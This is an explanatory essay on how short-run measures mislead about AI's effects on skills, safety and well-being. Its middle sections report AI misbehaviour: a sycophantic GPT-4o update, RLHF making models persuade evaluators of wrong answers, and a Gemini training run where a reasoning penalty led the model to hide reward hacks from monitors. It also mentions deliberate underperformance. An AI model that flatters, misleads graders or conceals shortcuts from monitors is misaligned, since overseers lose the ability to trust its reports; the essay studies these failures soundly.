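Most of the trials lasted about an hour. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that researchers have mostly used single sessions even to test methods meant to keep people thinking, such as making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. People may learn to click past such prompts once the novelty wears off, or they may get better at using AI to learn, but an hour-long trial can't detect either change.

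In one of the longer randomized studies, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without a chatbot. The chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower, according to Fan. To study longer periods or more people, researchers have to rely mostly on records of what people happened to do.

Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform, which selects problems based on each student's performance. They report that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve. Students' scores rose in unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of retention. A teacher who had only the unsupervised scores would have seen steady progress. Most other changes over those years, such as weaker preparation at school, should have moved both scores in the same direction,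 whereas AI use can explain why one rose and the other fell.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practice programming problems and compete for a rating like the one in chess. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for traces it might leave in their practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. Among ordinary users, those who showed this pattern more strongly gained fewer rating points. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, where the average gain was 300.

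Yao also examined users who had reached the finals of two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Among these users, the pattern had no clear link to rating gains. In one of the competitions, contestants who had started in the AI era tended to score *higher* if their practice had shifted further toward the pattern. He suggests that the qualifying rounds remove people who let AI do their practice for them and leave those who use it to practice better.

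That explanation fits the data but is far from proven. Practice habits didn't change suddenly when ChatGPT or Copilot appeared. The change was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to help, so some of it may have nothing to do with AI. Codeforces doesn't supervise its contests, so its ratings may also reflect AI use. The competition result is based on 80 appearances by 67 people, and the scores are for teams of three. The study's most useful lesson for measurement is that the same practice record can go with slower progress in one group and better results in another. An employer therefore can't tell from the record alone which kind of programmer produced it.

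In medicine, people worry that experts may lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Yao reports that after the doctors' clinics introduced AI that helps to spot adenomas, the share of colonoscopies *without* AI in which the doctors found at least one fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth.

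This was an observational study. If clinics began to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. A heavier workload could have had the same effect. The result is still worrying, because it comes from real patients over a longer period than any laboratory session, and because a clinic that monitored only its AI-assisted procedures could not have noticed the drop.

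### Does unassisted skill matter if AI is always there?

If a tool is reliable and always available, performance with it may be the outcome that matters, and a test without it measures a skill people don't need. Few people, for example, mind that calculators have made them worse at long division.

For the colonoscopies, rough arithmetic shows how often AI must be available for this argument to hold. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 30% of patients when they have AI (an invented figure) and 22.4% when they don't, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. Patients as a whole are then better off only if AI is available for at least 79% of procedures, since 0.79 × 30 + 0.21 × 22.4 is about 28.4. A hospital with AI in every room might therefore accept the loss of skill, but one with AI in half of its rooms should not.

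People also need skill to notice when AI is wrong. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions with this in mind, since a programmer who can't read Trio code can't check the Trio code an agent writes. Children also need some skills in order to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that fractions are a foundation for algebra, so a pupil who skips fractions because software can do them may be unable to learn algebra. Measuring unassisted ability is most important for skills that people use to supervise AI or to learn other skills.

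### What usage records can't show

AI companies have far more data about how people use assistants than any experimenter has. Fan discusses Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts more than four million conversations by task and by how people work with the assistant. About one in eight of these conversations concerns coursework. In nearly half of a separate collection of 574,740 student conversations, the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further discussion.

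This sounds like the behavior that went with poor learning in the trials, but the records don't show whether these students learned. Suppose two students each ask for a program that sorts a list, receive the same code and hand it in. Their conversations look identical, even if one has written many such programs and wants to save time while the other doesn't understand the code and still won't next week. The company observes Y but not K₀ or K₁, because it never sees what either student can do alone. If a student stops asking about sorting, they may have mastered it, dropped the course or switched to another assistant.

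Fan calls the wider problem the stock–formation gap. Usage records mostly describe people using a stock of skills they already have. In an analysis of 670 American occupations, AI use was concentrated in those that require more education. Experiments on learning measure something different, mostly in people whose skills are still forming, so their results don't contradict the usage records. A company can therefore have excellent evidence that AI helps skilled workers today and almost none about whether the next generation is acquiring the same skills.

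She proposes linking the two kinds of evidence for the same students, with their consent. Researchers would first test what each student can do without AI. They would then classify the student's conversations by topic and by who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting. Finally, they would give supervised tests on those topics, some immediately, some after a delay and some with unfamiliar problems. This would show whether students who delegate heavily tend to have weaker skills later, and in which subjects. To test whether heavy delegation *causes* weaker skills, a second part would randomly assign students to assistants that give answers, give hints or respond to the student's own attempt.

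Such a study would have to be large. By the usual standards, detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 people in each group, and detecting one of 0.1 takes nearly 1,600. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2, because everyday use is messier than a trial and software will misclassify some conversations. The second fractions trial, the largest by Liu and colleagues, found an effect of only 0.2 even right after participants lost access to the AI. Yet Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet minimum standards.

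Her own attempts to use public data ran into other problems. In one dataset, 181 students scored much higher on assignments with AI than on supervised exams without it. Exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and pressure, so the gap couldn't isolate the effect of AI. She also used software to sort work tasks by the kind of thinking they involve, based on the first verb in each description. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other but much less well with the software.

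Privacy may be the hardest part. A university that can connect students' private conversations to their exam results could use the conversations to look for cheating. Fan wants rules that keep the data from graders and let students refuse without penalty. Students who delegate most of their coursework would have the strongest reason to refuse, so the study could underestimate the problem, much as METR's second trial probably underestimated AI's benefits.

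## Do approval ratings and test scores show that an AI system is safe?

A student who asks a chatbot for an answer and gets it will usually be pleased, however well they later do in the exam. AI companies collect this kind of approval on a large scale and use it to decide which version of a model to release. They also train models on it, which makes approval a target as well as a measure.

### How a model learns from approval

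The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

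If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73%.

Finally, the assistant writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, which keeps the method affordable.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the reward used in training, the ratings that people would give, and whether the answer is correct. The reward is a proxy for the ratings, which are a proxy for correctness. Raters are often in a hurry, so they miss subtle errors and tend to favor long, assertive or flattering answers. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce these mistakes.

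### When the reward rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimize too far against a learned reward. Doing this with human raters would have taken a huge number of ratings, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and then optimized an assistant against the smaller models.

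One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favorite. A larger n means stronger optimization. Gao and colleagues measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the assistant's usual ones with a quantity d, where

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

and found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of choosing better answers, and the second is the damage from choosing answers that the small reward model overrates. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. For illustration, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

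| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing among 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing among ten. The small reward model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a formula with log d in place of the second d.

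Independent, bell-curve noise in the reward model (the regressional variant of Goodhart's law) would only slow the rise in the gold score, so it can't explain why the score fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise is of a different kind or another form of Goodhart's law is involved. One plausible explanation is that the reward model was trained on ordinary answers and inaccurately scores the unusual ones that strong optimization finds.

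Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing the assistant for moving away from its original behavior had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The gold model was also only a model, and the assistants were versions of GPT-3, which are very old. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, and correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the experiment by Gao and colleagues as the closest empirical forerunner of its own attempt to quantify how much overoptimization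 limits performance.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday, April 25, and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

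The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

Before the release, OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence about the update:

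| Evidence | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A trial with a small share of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety tests, mostly of harm by malicious users | Did not track sycophancy |
| Conversations between expert testers and the model | Some testers felt that its behavior was "slightly off" |

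The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on similar ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people into pressing thumbs-up would do well in both training and the trial. The other measures in these trials, usage patterns and side-by-side preferences, could easily favor such a model too.

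OpenAI had to choose between these numbers and the impressions of a few experts. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticize in hindsight, because the testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem and were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about every update, their warning would have meant little.

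OpenAI monitored the update for two days after its release before seeing that something was wrong. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and withdrawing the update fully took about another day. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behavior problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases.

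OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight "long-term user satisfaction" heavily. That would help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but not necessarily with dependence on a chatbot, because a dependent user can stay satisfied for years.

### Answers that look right

Flattery is often easy to recognize. Wen and colleagues looked for a harder problem, in which training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing.

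In their reading task, a model received two possible answers to a question about a long passage, and had to choose one and argue for it. Human evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the right answers in both tasks, so they could compare approval with correctness before and after RLHF.

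| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With one of the reward models for reading, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were making an effort. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and in the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

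The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own few test cases, and wrong programs often passed all of them. Its training had encouraged this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for a problem. The researchers chose that reward because people checking code in an earlier pilot had mostly used simple tests.

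Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that these results come mainly from mistakes in the set-up. They found that the training code cut each passage to its first few hundred words, which by their estimate made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it couldn't check whether answers were correct. Training could therefore only teach the assistant to sound right. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained models chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

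Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment for the general reward model, using a newer assistant and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer assistant but again cut its passages short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that real raters can't check long documents either, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on full texts. The first point has some merit, since a typical passage in the experiment was about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. But a rater who can skim the passage has more information than a reward model that isn't given it, and the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice.

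The critique greatly weakens the paper as evidence about how ordinary training affects models. But Chandna and colleagues give no other explanation for why the evaluators approved more wrong answers after training, and they didn't repeat the human study. Their retrained model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has checked whether its wrong answers had become more persuasive. For the programming task, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun the experiment.

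Both sides' results fit the simpler conclusion that training on grades can improve correctness when the grader has the evidence needed to recognize a correct answer. If the grader lacks that evidence, training mostly improves whatever the grader can see.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this text, usually with another model's help, for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might detect which test is running and print the expected result. Such tricks often appear in the reasoning, so counting mentions of them is a convenient way to measure how often models cheat.

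In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the course of training, features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who relied on that measure would have concluded that the model was cheating far less.

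A rough calculation shows how misleading the word count was. Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase in suspicious features.

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | 10% fewer |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 | about 4 times as many |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | 26% more |

On these assumptions, even the number of openly discussed hacks fell by only about a tenth. Use of the words fell much more, so the model's discussions of its hacks seem to have become shorter or less obvious in their wording.

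A penalty on the reasoning has this effect because the model can avoid it either by not taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time and earns 0.6 points on average, while a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time and earns 0.9. A penalty of 0.5 for admitting the shortcut reduces its average to 0.4, below the honest attempt, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns 0.9. Training reinforces whatever earns the most, so it will tend to favor unmentioned shortcuts even if the model never plans to hide anything.

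With these numbers, penalizing shortcuts detected in the solution itself would make honesty the best choice if the check caught more than 60% of silent shortcuts. At 60%, a silent shortcut would earn 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 on average, the same as honesty.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, since models can also get better at finding shortcuts during training. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

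Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The policy keeps the reasoning useful for monitoring but leaves some ugly text in it. It doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete, because even at the start of this run the model left about one hack in nine unmentioned. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

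### Safety benchmarks and general ability

Developers also give models standard sets of test questions on topics such as truthfulness, bias and resistance to misuse. These safety benchmarks don't depend on whether users are pleased, but they may measure general ability rather than safety.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model by its usual methods and present the higher safety scores as progress in safety research, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

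In terms of construct validity, these benchmarks lack discriminant validity. A simple correction is to compare a model with others of similar ability. Suppose that among existing models

safety score = 20 + 0.6 × capability score

and a company replaces a model that scores 60 on capability with one that scores 80. The formula predicts that the safety score will rise from 56 to 68. If the new model actually scores 70, a new safety technique can account for at most 2 of the 14 additional points, and even those might be noise.

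However, some kinds of safety improve with general ability. A model that knows more pharmacology will suggest fewer dangerous doses, and one that follows instructions better may be less likely to delete the wrong files. The 12 points in the example may therefore be a real improvement in safety, even though the safety technique didn't cause it.

The correlation matters most when a company claims credit for safety research or when funders decide what to support. *Safetywashing* proposes to define safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capabilities. This is a sensible way to find work that wouldn't otherwise happen, but it would be an odd way to define a safe product because it would exclude much of what keeps users from harm.

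The correlation poses a different problem for anyone deciding whether to release a model, because some dangers, such as skill in breaking into computer systems, grow with ability. A benchmark that mainly tracks ability could give better marks to a model that is more dangerous in these ways. A high average is also weak evidence about properties the benchmarks don't cover. GPT-4o's general test results looked good while its sycophancy went unmeasured, and coding agents can pass nearly all functional tests while leaving serious security holes in their code.

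The number of test prompts also limits what a safety score can show. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 independent test prompts, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. If each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in 2025 sent one similar prompt a week, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 1.5 million harmful answers a week. The true number could be far lower, but the test couldn't show it. The calculation also assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts and that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. Google's report addresses the second assumption in its assessment of chemical and biological risks, under the heading "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

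### Productivity figures as safety evidence

To judge risk, AI companies now try to measure how much their models already speed up their own employees' research. If AI can do most AI research, models might improve much faster, and people might have less chance to understand and control them. The evidence is hard to interpret. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes some observers who see the growing use of AI inside the companies as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of the software that researchers already use.

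Staff surveys, one kind of evidence used in safety assessments, can be unreliable. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and METR judged that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little information about the level of risk. Incentives are another problem in safety assessments. A company that has promised extra safeguards once AI speeds up its research beyond some point has a reason to prefer low estimates of that speedup, while its sales department would prefer high ones. Employees know what a survey is for, which could affect their answers even if nobody means to mislead.

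The other main kind of evidence is performance on tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by the report's publication, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

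This is much better evidence of what models can do than a survey. It doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, and the trend is too steep to be an artifact of a few odd tasks. But a model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, so a researcher who uses it doesn't get 27 hours of work without effort, because someone has to find out which tasks failed. This is easy in a benchmark, where the answers can be checked, but in research it is often unclear for weeks whether an idea worked.

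Time horizons can also grow very quickly while research as a whole speeds up much less. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the overall speedup is

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Research overall would then go 1.56 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.67, because the other work would still take 60% of the original time. An employee who reports a tenfold speedup on code and a manager who sees only a modest change in the pace of research could both be right.

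This may be why Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" even though it also finds that some components of the research are being automated while humans remain involved. The first finding is closer to the outcome that matters for risk, but the second may be the better warning, because the overall speedup can grow quickly as automation spreads. If AI also made half of the remaining work in the example ten times as fast (so that p is 70%), the overall speedup would rise from 1.56 to 2.7, and if p were 90%, it would be 5.3.

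The formula treats the work as a fixed list of tasks done one after another. Researchers may drop tasks or run more experiments, and a shortage of computing power may hold them back however fast they write code. A company would learn more by also tracking how long similar research projects take from start to finish, though few projects are similar enough to compare and the results would come late.

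### Measuring whether users are better off

Safety also includes how months of conversation affect a model's users. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, use "alignment myopia" to mean training models on what users like at the moment while paying too little attention to later consequences. They review evidence on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of control over their lives. In each area they find immediate benefits that ratings capture well and possible long-term harms that ratings miss. For example, someone who feels lonely may rate a comforting chatbot highly, and months later have less patience with friends who sometimes disagree.

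Denton and colleagues ran no new experiment, and the evidence they cite is mixed. In a year-long study, cancer specialists' early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. In other research, AI companions improved the long-term well-being of people who already had moderate social networks. Denton and colleagues don't claim that training on approval is the only cause of the harms, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

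Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them as a coach would. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Researchers would judge the mode by later outcomes such as regret, progress toward the user's goals and better relationships. Established questionnaires can measure some of these.

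Anderson and colleagues cite two studies in support. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily follow personal advice from AI without becoming better off, and Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic models made people more dependent on the models and less inclined to help others. These results give good reason to doubt that approval measures welfare, but they don't show that an assistant trained to push back would do better. Advice from friends may not raise well-being much either, and people's intentions to help others are themselves a proxy for whether they do.

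Training on later outcomes would also be difficult. Suppose a user asks in March whether to leave a job, leaves, and regrets it in September. By then the user may have had 200 more conversations with the assistant, and a new boss may have caused the regret. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, since it is hard to tell which answer led to the outcome. Immediate ratings are abundant and easy to connect to an answer, so training tends to return to them.

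In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned expert views and existing benchmarks into 809 measures of how an assistant behaves, such as whether it guides a student's reasoning or just does the homework. For each measure, one model played a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the assistant, and another judged the result. They tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations, which works out at three for each combination of measure, model and age group.

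The assistants showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke the behaviors they were testing, so these results don't show how often assistants behave harmfully in ordinary conversations. The judge's verdict matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the conversations they reviewed. The researchers' chance-corrected figure is 0.667, which implies that about half of the verdicts would have matched by chance.

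ImpactBench covers much that a thumbs-up misses, and it would probably have detected a model as sycophantic as the withdrawn GPT-4o. But the judge's agreement with experts shows only that it can recognize behavior they consider good or bad for people, not whether that behavior leaves people better off, and no real user took part in the simulated conversations. If developers trained on the scores, models could also learn to give answers that the judge scores highly, as earlier models learned to please raters. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that evaluations should ultimately relate model behavior to validated human outcomes, which would mean following real people for long enough to see how they fare.

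## How can a short-run measure be tested against a long-run outcome?

Researchers can't follow users for years after every update to a chatbot or coding assistant, so they need to know which early measures they can trust. Medicine has worked on this problem for decades, because a drug trial that measures survival can take ten years. Many trials therefore measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as tumor size.

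A surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. Heart attack patients with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the beats but raised the death rate.

### Prentice's criterion

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test. Once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, the criterion is

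W ⊥ Y given S

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Suppose we use exercise scores as a surrogate for learning, and look only at students who scored 70. If those who had AI do worse on a later exam than those who didn't, the score fails the criterion, because we can still learn something about the exam by asking who had AI.

A measure can be a valid surrogate for a long-run outcome under one treatment but not under another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out. For example, the acceptance rate of code suggestions might be a fair surrogate when a company makes the suggestions more accurate, but useless when it cuts each one to half its length.

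*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard", since the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect. That is fair, but the criterion is still useful because it leads researchers to look for effects that bypass the surrogate. A bigger practical difficulty is that checking it requires observing W, S and Y in the same people, which means waiting for the outcome at least once.

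### Predicting people and predicting effects

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe two levels at which a surrogate can be associated with an outcome. At the individual level, patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Someone choosing between treatments needs trial-level evidence, and the British agency NICE tells drug companies that individual-level association alone is not sufficient.

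In education too, a tool can improve a short-run measure without improving the long-run outcome. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, both AI tools raised practice grades but neither raised exam grades, even though students with better practice scores usually do better in exams.

It takes many trials to test whether effects on a short-run measure predict effects on a long-run outcome. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* combined 57 trials to see whether screening programs that reduced late-stage cancer also reduced deaths. The correlation between the two effects was 0.91 for lung cancer, 0.79 for breast cancer and 0.58 for bowel cancer. Even with 13 trials, the 95% interval for breast cancer ran from 0.49 to 0.94. Most trials of AI and learning have lasted about an hour, so there is little data for a similar comparison.

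A high trial-level correlation doesn't prove that a surrogate is valid. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, a simulation study, found that the correlation could be significant for an invalid surrogate and well below 1 for a valid one. It also notes that late-stage lung cancer tracks deaths so closely because most patients with it die, often soon after diagnosis, so using it as a surrogate may save little time.

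Weir and Taylor also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that justifies expecting any benefit in the outcome. If earlier trials put this threshold at a 10% gain in practice scores, a 4% gain from a new tutor would not justify expecting students to learn more.

### The surrogate index

A single short-run measure rarely captures a treatment's whole effect, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from a trial that records who got the treatment and their short-run measures, but ends before the long-run outcome can be measured. The second is older and includes both the short-run measures and the long-run outcome for each person. It need not record treatment.

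1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the outcome Y from the short-run measures S and background characteristics X, such as experience. The prediction, μ(s, x) = E[Y given S = s, X = x], is the surrogate index.
2. Use the model to calculate the index for everyone in the trial.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

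The estimate is correct under three assumptions. In the table, Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a person would have with and without the treatment, S(1) and S(0) are the short-run measures with and without it, and P indicates which dataset the person is in.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X, in the trial | Among similar people, who got the treatment had nothing to do with how they would have done. Random assignment ensures this. |
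| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in the trial | Prentice's criterion: the short-run measures capture the whole effect. |
| Comparability | P ⊥ Y given S and X | The same short-run results lead to the same outcome in both datasets. |

Suppose a company wants to know how a coding assistant affects the number of customer requests a developer completes in a year (Y). It has a short trial that measured weekly pull requests (S₁) and weekly hours spent reviewing colleagues' code (S₂). In records from before AI, the best prediction, leaving out a constant, was

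Y = 4S₁ + 6S₂

In the trial, AI raised S₁ by 2 and lowered S₂ by 1. The predicted effect is 4 × 2 + 6 × (−1) = 2 more requests a year.

Suppose that developers with AI also understand their own code less well, so later repairs take longer and they complete three fewer requests a year. Neither short-run measure captures this loss. The true effect is 2 − 3 = −1 requests a year, but the company would rely on the estimate of +2 and buy a tool that reduces its output. A larger trial would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

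The prediction can also be wrong when AI does no such harm. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy fails if something unmeasured affects both the short-run measure and the outcome. For example, able developers may open more pull requests and also, for other reasons, complete more requests. If the pull requests themselves account for only half of the coefficient of 4, the effect is 2 × 2 − 6 = −2. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for this kind of confounding.

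A company can at least ask how large an unmeasured effect would have to be to change its decision. If it thinks the direct effect of AI could be anywhere from −3 to +3, the true effect in the first version of the example lies between −1 and +5, so it could be a loss. If the predicted gain were 10, the true effect would lie between 7 and 13, which is still a gain.

### A test with nine years of data

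Athey and colleagues tested the index on a randomized trial of GAIN, a job program for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside County, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers tried to predict that result from Riverside's early results alone, using data on 13,725 people in three other counties to learn how early results relate to later ones.

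| Early data used | Effect so far | Surrogate index's estimate of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The early effect was almost twice the nine-year average, because the benefit faded. With 18 months of data, the index accounted for the fading and gave an estimate very close to that average. The researchers could also test Prentice's criterion directly, by checking whether the treatment still helped to predict the outcome once they knew the early results. The treatment still helped when they used nine months of data or less, but not when they used 18 months.

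The data supported the comparability assumption less well. Among people with the same early results, the employment rate was about one percentage point lower in Riverside than in the other counties, a small but statistically clear difference. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the 18 months of data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

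The conditions were also favorable, because the outcome was average employment, which includes the first 18 months, and the other counties had run versions of the same program at the same time. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a public library of indices that have passed such tests, each for a particular kind of program.

### Ready-made sets of measures

Athey and colleagues use advertising to show why several measures can be better than one. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in buying. An index based only on clicks will then overrate a clickbait advertisement. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error, because people fooled by clickbait leave quickly.

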